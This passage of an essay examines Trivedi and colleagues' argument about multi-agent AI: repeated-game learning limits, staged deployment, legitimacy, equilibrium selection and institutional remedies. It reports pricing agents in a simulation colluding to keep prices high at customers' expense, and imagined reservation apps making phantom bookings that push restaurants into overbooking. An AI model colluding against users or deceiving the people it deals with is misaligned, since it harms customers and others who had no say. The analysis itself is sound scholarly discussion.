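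Suppose both players show heads in the first round. Ann expects more heads and keeps showing heads. Bob also expects more heads, so he switches to tails for good and wins every round from then on. Ann has now seen both heads and tails, so she concludes that Bob is tossing his coin. Against a coin toss, heads is as good as tails, so she has no reason to change. Both players learned from the evidence and chose a best reply to their beliefs, but neither had considered the strategy the other was using.

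Adding more strategies to each player's list doesn't solve the problem, because the best reply becomes more complicated too. Nachbar proves that in many repeated games, if the players' beliefs don't already favour a particular outcome, each player chooses a strategy that the other had ruled out. Nachbar concludes that players may, but won't necessarily, fail to learn to predict each other.

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) reaches a stronger conclusion for games in which players don't know exactly how much their opponents value each outcome. In matching pennies, Ann wins if the two coins match and Bob wins if they differ. If Ann is certain to show heads and Bob predicts it, he shows tails, and if she predicts that, she no longer wants to show heads. Both can predict well only if at least one of them chooses at random. But a rational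 player randomises only when the two options are worth exactly the same, and if each player's values are drawn from a continuous range, the chance of an exact tie is zero. So in almost every round, at least one player predicts badly, whatever method they use to learn.

Nachbar's problem can arise even when both players want the coins to match. If Ann shows heads first and Bob shows tails, each may keep switching to what the other last showed, so they never match. But Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, notes that Nachbar requires players to be able to learn any path the game might take, including paths that a rational opponent would avoid. If they need to learn only the paths that follow from sensible play, they can learn to predict each other in many games where both gain by coordinating. The problem remains in games like matching pennies, but Foster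 and Young point out that even there an outside observer may find a regular pattern in average behaviour, which may be all a developer needs.

Theorists have also found idealised players that avoid the problem. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) describes a class of strategies that includes the best replies to beliefs about that class, but calls the solution "purely theoretical". *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the approach to more games. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), idealised agents also predict their own actions, which helps them reason about others that run similar algorithms. None of these results gives developers a practical system, but they show that mutual prediction is not contradictory in itself.

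Public forecasts can help too. *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium* (Kakade and Foster, 2008) describes a process in which all players respond to the same public prediction, and the frequencies of their actions approach a mixture of equilibria.

The endless chain is therefore a serious obstacle for a trading program that faces equally capable rivals, but a much weaker one for a system that deals with patients or small booksellers. A superintelligent system might predict such people far better than they could predict it. Trivedi and colleagues cite the failures of language models in repeated games as evidence against this possibility, but those results come from a 2025 paper and are weak evidence about much more capable systems.

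### Learning from a staged release

The developer lacks data only until the system is in use, and it can start small. If the bookseller buys 2,000 books a month and then 4,000, its margins are 9 and 8. It can use these to calculate the sellers' response and stop at 5,000, without trying the 10,000 that would have wiped out its profit.

The calculation assumes that the pattern continues. If sellers instead react suddenly once purchases reach 8,000 books a month, the company can't predict this from the earlier stages and finds the threshold only by crossing it. This does little harm if sellers return to their old prices when the company cuts back its purchases. Most of the theory of performative prediction assumes that they would, because, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* explains, the response to each deployment in the basic model doesn't depend on earlier deployments. Trivedi and colleagues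 expect many real changes to be hard to reverse, because people form habits and build infrastructure around the new arrangement.

Each stage also has to last long enough for people to adjust. A bookseller that measured its margin when sellers had only half adjusted would underestimate their response by half. Similarly, the one-step trials in Wang and colleagues' poker experiment missed most of the harm. A small release also can't reveal responses that are worthwhile only at full scale, such as a cook padding her videos to suit a new ranking rule.

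Trivedi and colleagues cite the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology may be too entrenched to change easily by the time its harms are undeniable. Staged release eases the dilemma where responses are quick, gradual and reversible. A more capable system could learn more from each stage but would still have to wait for slow responses to happen.

### What perfect foresight would leave open

Trivedi and colleagues have a second argument, which they consider sufficient even if a system could foresee every response. Suppose a navigation app can calculate exactly how many drivers to send down a side street to save the most time overall. Residents of the street never agreed to the extra traffic, and they may have no way to object or to explain that children play in the road. The calculation also relies on one trade-off between drivers' time and residents' quiet, and people reasonably disagree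 about what that trade-off should be.

The paper groups such concerns under legitimacy. In an open society, people affected by an important decision should be able to contest it, contribute what they know and demand reasons. Any single objective gives some values priority over others. A system can also change what people want, in which case satisfying their preferences is weak evidence that it serves them. The surveillance needed to predict everyone's behaviour may be unacceptable too. Trivedi and colleagues treat these concerns as limits on what a system may do, however good its results.

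This claim is about legitimacy, not performance. A system with perfect foresight would have a train-test-deploy gap of zero however unfairly it treated people. Legitimacy can affect performance, since people who consider a system illegitimate may resist it, as Leonia did when it closed its streets. But a system with perfect foresight would have predicted the closure and accounted for it. The remaining objection is moral and political. It is strongest where people can't refuse, so it applies more to residents affected by the traffic than to a small bookseller, who can decline the company's offer.

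### Choosing between equilibria

Trivedi and colleagues open their paper with an imagined evening in 2027 when reservation apps make phantom bookings, restaurants respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people can't get seated. The table below models this as a simple game. Each cell lists the app's payoff first and the restaurant's second.

| | Restaurant holds tables | Restaurant overbooks |
|---|---|---|
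| App books honestly | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| App makes phantom bookings | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The game has two equilibria. If the app books honestly and the restaurant holds tables, each gets 4 and would lose by changing alone. If the app makes phantom bookings and the restaurant overbooks, each gets only 2, but the app would get 0 if it alone became honest.

Perfect prediction doesn't help an app that takes the restaurant's behaviour as given. In the worse equilibrium, it correctly predicts that the restaurant will overbook, so it makes phantom bookings and gets the 2 it expected. If the app instead acts as a Stackelberg leader and visibly commits to honest booking, the restaurant's best reply is to hold tables, and both get 4. The objection from foresight therefore succeeds when there is one app and the restaurant believes its commitment.

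With many apps, it may fail. A restaurant with these payoffs does better by holding tables only if more than two thirds of its bookings come from honest apps. Suppose honest apps supply 90 per cent of bookings, and a new app that makes phantom bookings takes 30 per cent of the market evenly from the others. The honest share falls to 63 per cent, so restaurants start to overbook, and then the honest apps switch to phantom bookings too. Withdrawing the new app at that point would not restore the old equilibrium. If the new app had taken only 20 per cent of the market, the honest share would have been 72 per cent and restaurants would have kept holding tables.

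Trivedi and colleagues define equilibrium selection risk as the welfare of the old equilibrium minus the welfare of the new one. If welfare is the sum of the two payoffs, the risk here is 8 − 4 = 4. They suggest measuring welfare by either the sum or the lowest payoff, but these can rank equilibria differently. An equilibrium with payoffs of 9 and 1 has a higher sum than one with payoffs of 4 and 4, but a lower minimum. Choosing a measure therefore raises the same disagreement about values as before.

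In the paper, "cooperation" means the process by which a society reaches good equilibria and avoids bad ones. This can include competition. If two shops' software keeps prices high, a society that stops them is cooperating in this sense, even though the shops are cooperating in the everyday sense. The process need not end, because the equilibria keep moving. The title's claim that a solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative means that such a system would be poorly suited to taking part in this process, not that it would be hostile.

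### Remedies and objections

The paper's first remedy is adaptive evaluation, and its second is to design institutions along with AI systems. In the restaurant game, a fee of 3 for making phantom bookings would make honesty the better choice for an app whatever restaurants did, so restaurants could safely hold tables. Trivedi and colleagues suggest reputation systems and bidding rules for AI agents, as well as training rewards that change as the agent does. Someone still has to detect the phantom bookings and collect the fee, and apps will look for ways to avoid the fee, so the rules would need regular revision.

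The third remedy is to preserve people's ability to act for themselves, since a person who has lost the skill to judge a system's output has authority over it only in name. Trivedi and colleagues prefer tools that offer users options to tools that decide for them, and want developers to measure how a system affects users' skills when they evaluate it.

Critics could reply that a single well-aligned system would be easier to oversee than many interacting ones, which can collude, deadlock or race to the bottom. Trivedi and colleagues answer that even a single system would have to operate among people, institutions and other software, and would have no backup if its alignment were slightly wrong. This is a good reason to design any system with interaction in mind, but it doesn't show that many systems would be safer, and they concede that decentralisation offers no guarantees.

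Competition could produce cooperation if users and regulators abandon systems that behave badly, but according to Trivedi and colleagues, this requires repeated dealings between identifiable partners, ways to punish bad behaviour, and enough time to act before the damage accumulates. They say AI systems often fail these conditions, and give pricing agents as an example. But the pricing programs in Calvano and colleagues' simulation met the same rival repeatedly and could punish it, which is how they kept prices high. The sellers cooperated at the expense of customers, who had no part in it. Trivedi and colleagues also don't estimate how often real deployments fail the conditions.

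The remaining objection is that existing laws and regulators are enough. Trivedi and colleagues reply that a capable system can search for gaps in the rules faster than regulators can close them. They add that society didn't rely on lawsuits alone to make cars and medicines safe. Cars also needed seatbelts and crumple zones, and medicines must pass clinical trials before sale. These examples support requirements on how developers design and test AI, but regulators could impose them without the change in research methods that the paper calls for. Trivedi and colleagues leave open how much effort should move from making individual systems more capable to designing the institutions around them.
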